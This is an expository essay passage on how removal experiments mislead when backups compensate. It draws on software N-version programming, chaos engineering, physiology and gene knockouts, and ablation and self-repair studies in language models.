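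The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students. They called the experiment a small classroom exercise and argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study, in which programmers worked in six languages and only one of the first 82 faults had an identical counterpart in another program.

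Knight and Leveson replied about five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They argued that a backup's usefulness depends on whether two versions fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults differ. The UCLA study had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. Its specification also prescribed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ. A later experiment for NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 versions and a development method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, it confirmed their result. This is stronger evidence than their own experiment because it addresses the complaint about method.

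One of the critics' arguments is harder to dismiss, namely that a system of several versions gives a wrong result only if a majority make *similar* errors, since a voter can detect when all three answers differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that never answered would then be perfectly reliable. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. Swedish railways controlled signals with a pair of programs and turned the signals red when the two disagreed, so a disagreement was fairly harmless. A backup in a heated room, or in an aircraft that has to land, must keep doing the job.

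Extra versions still made failures roughly 17 times rarer in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Groups of three versions failed on 0.00004 of inputs on average, compared with 0.0007 for single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times, according to a calculation from the published rates. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence had failed for this one program, and that engineers should not rely on that assumption where lives are at stake.

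It would be very hard to show that the assumption holds for such systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify it at the reliability life-critical software needs. American aviation rules, for example, allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Changing how people work may not help much either. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) modelled why versions fail together and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would have little effect.

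Most programmers avoided the method for decades because of its cost, but *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun to try it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. If one model writes every version, the versions share an author as well as a specification, which is another reason to measure their joint failures directly.

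### Backups that fail unnoticed

A backup can also hide a failure. If A fails and B takes over without an alarm, the room stays as warm as before and the tenants do not realise that only one controller still works. If B fails while idle, nothing changes until A next fails, on average 100 nights later. Engineers call these hidden failures. The two alarm clocks have the same problem, because someone who wakes at five every morning may not notice that only one of them still rings.

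This is why standby equipment needs regular tests. Suppose that B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking on each idle night and that only a test can reveal it. If the tenants test B every 20 nights and repair it when necessary, it is broken on about 1% of nights. If they test it once a year, it is broken on about 16% of nights, and the pair fails on about 16 nights in 10,000 instead of one. If they never test it, it has a two-in-three chance of being broken after three years. B's 99% reliability therefore depends on regular testing and repair.

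The obvious way to check whether B starts is to turn A off for an evening. This is a removal test on A, used here to check B and the switch. The room will stay warm if the backup works. If it gets cold, A has been working without a backup, perhaps for months.

Taking equipment out of service, however, leaves the system with less protection in the meantime. In NEI's valve example, the valve's time closed for maintenance has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.0035, compared with 0.002 for its individual failures to open.

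Netflix made removals of this kind routine. In 2011 its engineers described Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers while customers are using the service. It runs during working hours, when staff are there to deal with any trouble. If customers notice nothing, the backups have worked as intended. The server was handling customers' requests until the program shut it down, so the lack of a noticeable effect doesn't show that it was doing nothing.

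The practice spread to other companies as chaos engineering. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, which at Netflix was the number of videos that customers start each second. They predict that a particular fault will leave this measure unchanged, then cause the fault to try to disprove the prediction. Netflix later built a system that turns the removal test into a controlled experiment by sending a small share of requests to servers with a deliberate fault and a similar share to normal servers.

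Shutting down one server at a time reveals little about failures with a common cause, so Netflix also built tools that remove many servers at once. Chaos Gorilla simulates the loss of a group of data centres, and Chaos Kong simulates the loss of an entire region. Latency Monkey makes services respond slowly instead of stopping them. A slow service, like a scrambled A, can be harder to deal with than one that has stopped, because the switch may not detect it. None of these tools would find a fault that every server shares and only a rare request triggers, like the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs.

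### Do backups make people careless?

The calculations so far assume that people behave the same way whether or not there is a backup. Sagan (2004) questioned this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities, but Sagan argued that adding them might make the facilities less secure.

He gave three reasons. The first is common-mode error, because each new guard might also help the attackers from inside. The second is social shirking, in which each guard leaves the work to the others. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel well protected take greater risks.

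The first reason applies even if no one is careless, and a made-up example shows how strong it can be. Each guard has a 10% chance of missing an intruder, independently of the others, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor who can defeat the whole system. An attack succeeds about 10% of the time with one guard, 0.40% with three, and 1.0% with ten. Beyond the third, each extra guard increases the risk of treachery by more than it reduces the risk of missing an intruder.

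Carelessness has to be severe to have the same effect in the heated room. If the tenants stop servicing A because they have B, and the failures are independent, the pair still cannot do worse than B alone. If they neglect both controllers equally, each must fail on more than 10% of nights before the pair does worse than one controller in good condition. With a β of 5%, that threshold falls to about 8%. Sagan's argument is therefore most worrying where neglect affects every backup at once, or where people respond to the extra protection by taking on more dangerous work.

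Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), endorsed all three and added a fourth, remarking that many attempts to improve security weaken it. A simulation can show that these effects would follow from certain assumptions about guards, but measuring their size requires records of real guards.

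If people do adjust to having a backup, the measured effect of removing it depends on how long it is gone. Suppose the tenants have neglected A until it fails on 5% of nights. If we unplug B for one night without warning, the room has a 5% chance of going cold. If we take B away for good and the tenants start servicing A again, the chance settles at 1%.

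## Removal experiments in organisms

Physiologists and geneticists have removed many working regulators from animals and cells, and in some cases they then removed the backups too. We can compare their results with those for the heated room, except that nobody designed an organism's backups or has a complete list of them.

### Two hormones that raise blood sugar

If the level of glucose in the blood falls too low, the liver releases more until the level recovers. Two hormones can set this off quickly, glucagon from the pancreas and adrenaline from the adrenal glands. To find out how much each contributes, Rizza, Cryer and Gerich (1979), in *Role of Glucagon, Catecholamines, and Growth Hormone in Human Glucose Counterregulation*, gave healthy volunteers a dose of insulin, which lowers blood glucose, and measured their recovery. They repeated this on separate days while suppressing glucagon,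 blocking the effects of adrenaline, or doing both. Six volunteers went through all four versions. This was their average blood glucose after 90 minutes:

| What the drugs disabled | Glucose (mg per decilitre) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 |
| Adrenaline | No significant change |
| Glucagon | 72 |
| Both | 52 |

Adrenaline contributes nothing by the removal test, and glucagon contributes 20 mg. Yet disabling both causes a loss of 40 mg. Adrenaline must account for part of this, because blocking it when glucagon is already gone causes a loss of 20 mg. Glucagon fully compensates for the loss of adrenaline, but adrenaline compensates for only about half of the loss of glucagon. If we treat the non-significant change from blocking adrenaline alone as zero, the Shapley value is 30 mg for glucagon and 10 mg for adrenaline.

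Blood adrenaline rose even when glucagon was working normally, so adrenaline is not an idle standby like B. With glucagon suppressed, it peaked nearly twice as high. Blood glucose had also fallen further on those days, to 36 mg instead of 47, and the extra adrenaline was probably a response to the lower glucose itself. That would make adrenaline more like a second heater with its own thermometer, the arrangement that Lewis's chains of dependence could not handle.

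Somatostatin, the drug that suppressed glucagon, also suppresses growth hormone, so the loss of either hormone could have caused the result. Rizza and colleagues checked this in seven other volunteers by giving somatostatin and then replacing one hormone at a time. Replacing glucagon restored a normal recovery, but replacing growth hormone did not. Putting the removed part back is a good way to check that the intended part was responsible, but few removal tests include this step.

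Even with both hormones disabled, glucose rose from 36 mg to 52. The liver may respond directly to low glucose, or nerves may act on it, but the blockade may also have been incomplete. The drugs that block adrenaline compete with it for the same receptors, and when glucagon was suppressed as well, the volunteers' adrenaline rose to six to eight times its level under somatostatin alone. The extra adrenaline worked against the blockade. In an earlier experiment, patients who had lost their adrenal glands recovered normally from low glucose, but hardly recovered at all under somatostatin. Both hormones were more completely removed in that experiment, and any third mechanism contributed very little.

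The same arrangement operates after meals, as well as in the artificial emergency caused by an insulin injection. Cryer, Tse and colleagues (1984), in *Roles of glucagon and epinephrine in hypoglycemic and nonhypoglycemic glucose counterregulation*, studied the hours after people drink glucose, when the body has to switch from using that glucose to making its own. Glucagon again had the main role, and adrenaline largely compensated when glucagon was deficient.

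Growth hormone may have appeared unimportant because the test lasted only 90 minutes, which can be too short to reveal the effect of a slow controller. According to *Hypoglycaemia in adrenal insufficiency*, growth hormone and another hormone, cortisol, work against low glucose over a longer period, and two studies showed their effect by infusing insulin continuously.

### Blood pressure and its swings

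Baroreceptors are nerve endings that sense stretch in the walls of large arteries. When blood pressure rises, their signals lead the brain to slow the heart and relax the blood vessels. When it falls, the brain does the opposite. Cowley, Liard and Guyton (1973), in *Role of the baroreceptor reflex in daily control of arterial blood pressure and other variables in dogs*, cut these nerves and recorded the dogs' blood pressure around the clock. Average pressure was only about a tenth higher than in normal dogs. But a normal dog's pressure stayed between roughly 85 and 115 mmHg for most of the day, while the pressure of a dog without the reflex often fell to 50 or rose above 160.

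Radaelli, Mancia and colleagues followed the effects for longer in *Patterns of cardiovascular variability after long-term sino-aortic denervation in unanesthetized adult rats* (2019). They compared 33 normal rats with 10 whose baroreceptor nerves they had cut.

| | Normal rats | 1 day after cutting | 3 days | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pressure (mmHg) | 95 | 95 | 103 | 87 |
| Variance of pressure (mmHg²) | 12 | 59 | 61 | 64 |

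The average rose a little by the third day, but at seven months it did not differ significantly from normal. The variance was about five times normal from the first day and never recovered. The researchers also tested whether the nerves had grown back, and at seven months they could not detect the reflex in any of the operated rats.

Whether the reflex made a difference therefore depends on what we take its target to be. If the target is the average pressure, its impact after seven months is about zero. If the target is instead to stay within 10 mmHg of the rat's own average, and the readings follow a bell curve, the variances in the table imply that a normal rat is in range about 99.7% of the time and an operated one about 79%. Cowley and colleagues concluded that the reflex mainly limits variation rather than setting the long-term level. The figures for both species fit this well, and they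 also show that no backup took over limiting variation in seven months.

It is harder to explain why the average came back. Perhaps the reflex never controlled it and something else did, such as the kidneys' control of salt and water. Or perhaps the reflex did help to control it and a backup took over. Radaelli and colleagues consider several candidates, including adaptation in the brain and pressure sensors in the heart and lungs, whose signals travel along the vagus nerve. In an earlier experiment on cats, researchers cut the vagus as well as the baroreceptor nerves, and average pressure did not rise. This counts against the sensors in the heart and lungs but leaves the other candidates open. There may also be sensors inside the skull. *On the regulation of arterial blood pressure by an intracranial baroreceptor mechanism* reports that rats with the baroreceptor and vagus nerves cut on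 one side had much the same blood pressure response to a small rise in pressure around the brain as intact rats.

Thrasher (2005), in *Baroreceptors, baroreceptor unloading, and the long-term control of blood pressure*, notes that people have argued for more than 75 years about whether baroreceptors control average blood pressure in the long term. He distinguishes cutting the nerves from unloading the baroreceptors, which means lowering the pressure that they sense. Both reduce the signal to the brain and should raise blood pressure at first. The brain may in time stop responding to the missing signal after the nerves are cut, but keep trying to correct a false reading of low pressure during unloading.

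The effect of removing a controller also depends on the test conditions. Some experimenters held rats still to take readings and concluded that rats without the reflex had permanently high blood pressure. Recordings from undisturbed rats gave a normal average. Restraint is stressful, and these rats no longer had the reflex to dampen its effect. In *The role of arterial baroreceptors in the regulation of arterial pressure*, McRitchie, Vatner and colleagues deliberately disturbed blood pressure by injecting conscious dogs with drugs that raise or lower it. The peak change was two to four times as large in dogs without the reflex as in dogs with it.

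A long-lasting disturbance can also affect average pressure. *Arterial baroreceptor denervation impairs long-term regulation of arterial pressure during dietary salt* reports on eight denervated rats and six sham-operated rats, all fed increasingly salty food over several weeks. As the title indicates, the denervated rats regulated their long-term pressure less well. The reflex may therefore help to control average pressure, at least when the diet makes that difficult, and a removal test on an ordinary diet would not reveal it.

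### Mice without MyoD

A protein called MyoD switches on genes that make a cell become muscle. It can convert connective-tissue cells in a dish into muscle cells, which suggested that it might be the master regulator of muscle development (Arnold and Braun, 1996, *Targeted inactivation of myogenic factor genes reveals their role during mouse myogenesis*). Rudnicki, Braun and colleagues bred mice without a working MyoD gene (1992, *Inactivation of MyoD in mice leads to up-regulation of the myogenic HLH*). To their surprise, the mice were viable and fertile, and their muscles looked normal under the microscope.

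A related gene, Myf5, was probably compensating for the missing MyoD. Myf5 activity normally drops sharply at about day 12 of gestation, when MyoD first appears, but in the mice without MyoD it was still raised after birth. Rudnicki and colleagues inferred that MyoD normally suppresses Myf5. In support of this, mice with one working copy of MyoD instead of two also had raised Myf5 activity, though less than mice with none. If this is right, the backup responds to the loss of MyoD itself, not to a shortage of muscle, much as B's switch responds to A's failure and not to the cold.

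Mice without Myf5 also had normal muscles at birth. *MyoD or Myf-5 is required for the formation of skeletal muscle* (Rudnicki and colleagues, 1993) describes mice bred without either gene. The pups were born alive but could not move, and they soon died. They had no skeletal muscle and no sign of the cells that would have formed it. Skeletal muscle therefore needs at least one of the two genes, even though removing either one alone had almost no effect.

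The joint removal of MyoD and Myf5 also affected a third gene of the same family, Mrf4, which lies next to Myf5 on the chromosome. Some mutations that disable Myf5 also reduce the activity of Mrf4. Experiments published in 2004 compared three Myf5 mutations and found that mice lacking both MyoD and Myf5 can still form some skeletal muscle if Mrf4 is left intact. The original experiment had therefore unintentionally disabled two backups instead of one. Mice survive the loss of either MyoD or Mrf4 alone, but *Overlapping functions of the myogenic bHLH genes MRF4 and MyoD* (1998) reports that mice without both have a severe shortage of muscle.

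Damage to neighbouring DNA can also make a gene look more important than it is. The first mice without Myf5 died at birth because their ribs were incomplete and they could not breathe, even though the cells that form ribs do not use Myf5. The rib defect apparently came from the way researchers had altered the chromosome, because *Myf-5 revisited* (Kaul and colleagues, 2000) described mice without Myf5 that had normal ribs. Arnold and Braun had noticed that the earliest muscle cells in the first mice appeared about two days late, when the backup gene MyoD became active, and had reasonably suggested that the rib cells missed a signal from them. The mice with normal ribs had the same delay, which counts against this explanation.

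Myf5 only partly replaces MyoD. *MyoD is required for myogenic stem cell function in adult skeletal muscle* reports that muscle without MyoD regenerates very poorly after an injury. It also reports that in mice with a mutation that causes a form of muscular dystrophy, and whose muscle therefore constantly needed repair, losing MyoD made the disease much worse and the mice died early. Competition matters too. Fewer mice without MyoD survive to weaning than expected when their litter includes normal pups, but this does not happen when the whole litter lacks MyoD. Neither effect would have appeared in uninjured mutants kept apart from normal mice.

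The result also depends on whether an experiment removes a gene or the cells that use it. A review, *Evolution of Somite Compartmentalization*, describes mice in which cells that switched on Myf5 also made a toxin and died. MyoD could not make up for the loss, and the review concludes that MyoD can replace the Myf5 protein but not the missing cells. Whether one gene can replace the other also varies between species, since zebrafish die without MyoD even when they have Myf5.

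### Backups that the removal itself switches on

MyoD suppresses Myf5, the gene that can replace it, and other genes also suppress their own backups. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* notes that in mice, the protein Rpl22 destabilises the messenger RNA (mRNA) of a closely related gene. Cells build proteins from mRNA, the working copy of a gene, so when Rpl22 disappears, the cell can make more of the related protein. The study looked at cancers, where cells often lose genes, and found that the amounts of related proteins can change in ways that make up for the loss.

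In such cases, the effect of a removal may depend on the method. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi and colleagues (2015) studied egfl7, a zebrafish gene that helps blood vessels form. Embryos developed serious blood-vessel defects when the researchers temporarily blocked the gene's mRNA with a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that binds to it. But most embryos with a permanent mutation in the same gene looked normal.

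Morpholinos can be toxic or block the wrong genes, which might have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers injected the morpholino into fish that already had the mutation. If toxicity were causing the defects, these fish should have been affected as badly as fish without the mutation, but they were much less sensitive. The emilin genes, which make similar proteins, were also more active in the mutants but not in the morpholino-treated embryos. Giving the treated embryos extra emilin mRNA reduced their defects. These results are strong evidence that the mutation had activated a backup and the morpholino's temporary block had not.

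Some mutations lead cells to raise the activity of genes with sequences similar to the damaged gene, a response biologists call transcriptional adaptation. El-Brolosy and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, studied this response in zebrafish and mouse cells. Cells destroy many kinds of faulty mRNA, and this destruction, rather than the missing protein, seems to trigger the response. Mutants that made no mRNA from the damaged gene did not show the response, and they had more severe defects than mutants that made faulty mRNA and then destroyed it.

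Suppose heater B switched on only in response to broken pieces of heater A. Smashing A would then start B and keep the room warm, but removing A whole would leave B off and the room would go cold. An experimenter who wants to know what A does without B's help should therefore remove it whole. In zebrafish, that means deleting the entire gene, or at least the part that starts production of its mRNA. Fischer's rule of removing A while keeping B's switch open has the same purpose.

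Research since 2025 has explained part of the mechanism. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* identifies a protein, ILF3, that connects the destruction of faulty mRNA to the increased activity of related genes. In the same study, some short pieces of RNA introduced into cells activated the related genes by themselves, provided that the sequences were similar enough, so the backup can start even when nothing is missing. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* lists evidence for the response in worms, silkworms, zebrafish, mice and human cells, but adds that researchers still disagree about exactly what triggers it.

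Geneticists now often make both small mutations in a gene and complete deletions of it. *HoxB-derived hoxba and hoxbb clusters are essential for the anterior–posterior positioning* concerns the genes that determine where a zebrafish's front fins grow. In fish that already lacked one cluster of these genes, a small mutation in another gene, hoxb5b, had a milder effect than losing the whole cluster that contains it. When the researchers deleted hoxb5b completely, some embryos had no front fins, but there were only 3 of these among 120 embryos, and simple inheritance predicts about seven or eight. Other embryos with the same combination of deletions merely had shorter fins. Transcriptional adaptation could explain why the small mutation was milder, but not why the complete deletion sometimes lacked its full effect.

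Another zebrafish study shows more clearly that transcriptional adaptation may not explain every mild result. Fish with a mutation in the gene fn1a vary greatly in how badly their hearts develop, and they still have about a quarter of the normal amount of fn1a mRNA. In *A genetic modifier links integrin α5 to the phenotypic variation*, a large deletion reduced this to about 0.5%, but the hearts varied as before, and the study links the variation to a different gene. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* examined wild yeast with naturally damaged genes. The yeast destroyed faulty mRNA, but there was no sign that this raised the activity of related genes.

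When a permanent deletion and a temporary block give different results, both can be correct. The deletion shows how an organism develops without ever having the gene, while the block shows what the gene does in an organism that has been relying on it. The tenants example showed the same difference between losing B for one night and losing it for good. Researchers have found similar compensation within a single run of a language model.

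### Deleting nearly every gene in yeast

Giaever and colleagues (2002), in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, deleted 96% of the known genes of baker's yeast, one at a time, whereas each experiment above tested a regulator already thought to be important. They gave each strain a unique short DNA sequence as a barcode, so that they could grow thousands of strains in one flask and see which ones grew more slowly. Yeast can grow in a rich broth after losing any one of about 80% of its genes.

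Deleting a yeast gene may make no difference even if the gene has no backup, so harmless deletions alone don't show that most yeast genes have backups. For example, deleting a gene that yeast needs to digest the sugar galactose has no effect in a broth that contains glucose instead, because there is no galactose to digest. Similarly, removing A on a warm summer night doesn't show whether there is a standby in the cellar.

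Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, therefore ran 1,144 tests on the deletion strains, using many different chemicals and environmental stresses. They found that 97% of deletions measurably affected growth in at least one test. With so many tests, some of these effects may be due to chance, and a gene's effect under an unusual chemical may have little to do with why yeast has the gene. Even so, most of the genes that seemed useless in rich broth are probably useful under some other condition.

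However, a gene can be useful without being a controller. The galactose gene makes an enzyme that helps break down any galactose present. Like the bottle cap, the gene affects the outcome but does not respond to it. To find out whether a gene controls anything, we would need a disturbance test like the one McRitchie and colleagues used for blood pressure.

Increased gene activity does not reliably show which genes an organism needs. In four of the conditions that Giaever and colleagues tested, fewer than 7% of the genes that became more active were also necessary for optimal growth. Some of the others may have had backups and some may have become more active for no useful purpose, but deleting one gene at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

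Deleting two genes together directly tests whether one backs up the other. Costanzo and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, made more than 23 million double mutants of yeast. They predicted the growth of each from its two single mutants. If deleting one gene reduces growth to 90% of normal, deleting another reduces it to 80%, and the genes act independently, the double mutant should grow at 0.9 × 0.8, or 72% of normal. Growth below the prediction is a negative interaction, and growth above it is a positive one.

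A and B have an extreme negative interaction. Removing either one reduces the share of good mornings to about 99% of what the pair achieves. We would therefore predict 98% with both removed, but the actual figure is 0.8%. In a room with no standby, A's own sensor and heater have a positive interaction, because A does nothing without its sensor and removing the heater as well makes no further difference.

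The yeast map contains about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. Negative interactions tend to connect genes with related functions, as we would expect if some of them back each other up. But a negative interaction doesn't prove that either gene is a backup for the other. Two deletions may each weaken the same machinery, which can tolerate one fault but not both, even though neither part can do the other's work. And if a pair shows no interaction, a third gene may be covering for both, as Mrf4 can for MyoD and Myf5. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which makes some 36 billion possible sets of three, too many to delete one by one.

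### Copies and unlike parts

Some of yeast's backups arise when a cell accidentally duplicates a gene. Both copies may survive for millions of years, and one can often stand in for the other. Gu and colleagues (2003), in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, estimated that duplicates account for at least a quarter of the yeast deletions that have no visible effect. The rest, up to three quarters, have other explanations, such as a different chemical route to the same product or a gene that the yeast did not need in the broth used for the test.

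Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, use "degeneracy" for cases where structurally different parts can do the same job. For example, glucagon and adrenaline are quite different molecules from different organs, but both can make the liver release glucose. Identical parts that do the same job, such as two identical heaters, are redundant instead. The distinction matters for common-cause failures, because a disease of the pancreas may leave the adrenal glands untouched. However, Knight and Leveson's programs are a reason not to rely too much on such differences.

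Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, turned the idea into a measure. Their method varies the activity of a group of parts at random and calculates how much information the system's output carries about the variation. It repeats this for groups of every size, up to the whole system. If every part affects a separate aspect of the output, half of the parts will on average account for half of the information. If they account for more than half, their effects overlap. The measure adds up this excess over all group sizes.

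The score is low when every part acts separately, because nothing overlaps. It is also low when the parts can affect the output only in the same way, because they have little information to share. It is high when parts have overlapping effects on some outputs and independent effects on others. We therefore have to specify which outputs we are examining, and it would be a mistake to examine only the one that the backup protects.

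Low blood sugar normally makes the heart beat faster, but in the blood-sugar experiment it no longer did so when Rizza and colleagues blocked adrenaline. A researcher who measured only glucose would have missed this and concluded that adrenaline was doing nothing.

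## Ablation experiments in neural networks

Researchers can remove part of a neural network much more cleanly than a physiologist can remove part of an animal, because they have the complete wiring diagram, can read every value in it, and can repeat a run exactly with one change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that this nearly reverses the usual difficulties of causal research, because the causal model is certain but has an enormous number of parts with no obvious meaning.

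A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one word to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which works on each word separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score, or logit, for each possible next word.

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace the output of one part of a network with zero, with its average, or with its output on another input, and treat the resulting change in the model's scores as the part's importance. The last method is also called activation patching. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of recording a component's activity on "The managers" and inserting it into a run on "The manager". If the model's preference then shifts from "is" towards "are", the component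 carries information about whether the subject is plural.

### Heads that take over

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary. Across such sentences, the model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average. Three heads, called name movers, contributed most to this margin by copying the right name to the end of the sentence.

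When they ablated all three heads, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people, the margin fell by only 5%. They then searched the ablated model and found eight other heads that had taken over, which they called backup name movers.

The name movers would seem hardly to matter if this ablation were the only evidence. Wang and colleagues had found them with a different method, path patching, which changes a head's output only on its direct route to the final scores and leaves the other heads unchanged. In the heated room, this would be like removing A while holding B's switch open.

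McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated a whole layer of attention heads at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word while everything else stays fixed. The total effect also includes the responses of later layers.

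For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be larger because later layers may depend on the missing output. When the researchers ablated layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the model's top prediction, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

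The MLP response does not require a backup. Suppose a ventilator in the heated room removes 7 °C of every 10 °C that A supplies. If we unplug A, the ventilator has nothing to remove, and the room cools by only 3 °C. The removal test would therefore attribute only 3 °C of warming to A, although A supplied 10 °C and no other heater has replaced it.

### Partial repair on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of selected prompts. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the self-repair was larger than the head's own contribution,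 so the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair is less of a problem for researchers who only want to separate important parts from unimportant ones. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and they stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. Incomplete repair is a bigger problem for parts near the cutoff between important and unimportant.

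Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups came from dropout, a training method that disables parts of a network at random. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so backups can arise without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. They observed that GPT-2's backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text without any ablation. If so, these heads, unlike B, do not sit idle until they are needed.

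Some apparent repair may simply be an effect of normalization, the step in which a model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size before producing its scores. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head should lower the score to 14.5, but if rescaling increases everything by 2%, the score is about 14.8. The model seems to have repaired 0.3 of the lost 0.5, although no other part has changed what it does.

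Rushing and Nanda confirmed this effect with a head in the last layer of a small model, where only the rescaling could compensate. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the right word's score. They estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but regard this as only a rough guide. Elsewhere they give a similar figure as a share of self-repair.

### Causes that single ablations miss

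Mueller argues that researchers who rely on ablation have inherited the counterfactual theory of causation and its trouble with redundant causes. Suppose two neurons are active and either one alone can raise a third neuron's activity nearly to its maximum. Removing one makes little difference, so a search that removes one neuron at a time will miss both. He thinks backup heads are easier to find, because researchers can remove the main component and search again. But they must first find the main component, and a nearly perfect backup would hide it too.

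Mueller argues that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case researchers would systematically overlook those kinds. This is his answer to the objection that a search through thousands of components can miss a few without much harm. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so removing any one of them has some measurable effect.

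Mueller's main remedy is to activate components as well as ablate them. A component should count as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour, or if activating it where it was inactive produces the behaviour. In the heated-room example, this means installing A in the unheated room as well as removing it from the pair. Mueller also recommends more varied inputs, because a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may seem interchangeable in questions about countries but not in other questions. He also suggests that researchers build toy networks with known redundancy to test their methods.

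*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to logic gates inside a network. An AND gate needs all its inputs, so removing any one of them from a normal run turns it off. An OR gate needs only one, so restoring any one of them to a corrupted run turns it on. The study reports that existing methods cannot recover complete OR gates, and it combines both tests, which together can distinguish the two kinds of gate.

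Testing every combination of components would avoid all these problems, but there are far too many. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes. Even the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified as the circuit for the name task have about 67 million subsets. They wanted to check that removing any subset would affect the circuit and the whole model alike, so they tested a sample. They found no serious differences when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they chose heads one at a time to make the difference between the circuit and the whole model as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin, so their account of the circuit was still incomplete.

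Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, reduce the computation needed by starting from a known set of main components. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the main set present and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect of ablation grows. With GPT-2's three name movers as the main set, this takes only 284 evaluations. They prove that measurements of single parts in an intact network can fail to distinguish a perfectly idle backup from a part that does nothing.

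In their version of the name task, removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together, a negative interaction like those in the yeast map. The new method ranked a random backup above a random non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the backups' response depends on which heads are missing.

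Someone has to supply the main set for the method, and it worked less well on other tasks. Gong and colleagues compared its rankings with direct measurements of how much repair each head did. The rankings matched the measurements better than chance in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

### Does anything switch on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most apparent self-repair is already under way before the ablation. They tested versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral on judging whether statements were true or false. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are newer than GPT-2 but much smaller than the strongest current models. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer.

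The researchers changed the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal value through a neutral one to the value for the opposite answer, instead of deleting the neurons. A standby like B would do nothing until the signal became weak enough, and then start. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contribution in proportion to it, and 52 of these contributed less when the signal was stronger. Some worked against the right answer in the intact model. Ablation would reduce this effect, as unplugging A stops the ventilator from removing heat.

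However, a backup can also produce a proportional response. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-2's backup heads together added 0.57 to the margin before the ablation and 1.68 after it, so they did more than stop opposing the name movers. They are like a second heater with its own thermometer, which always runs a little and runs harder when A is weak. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both responses in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads one at a time, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it.

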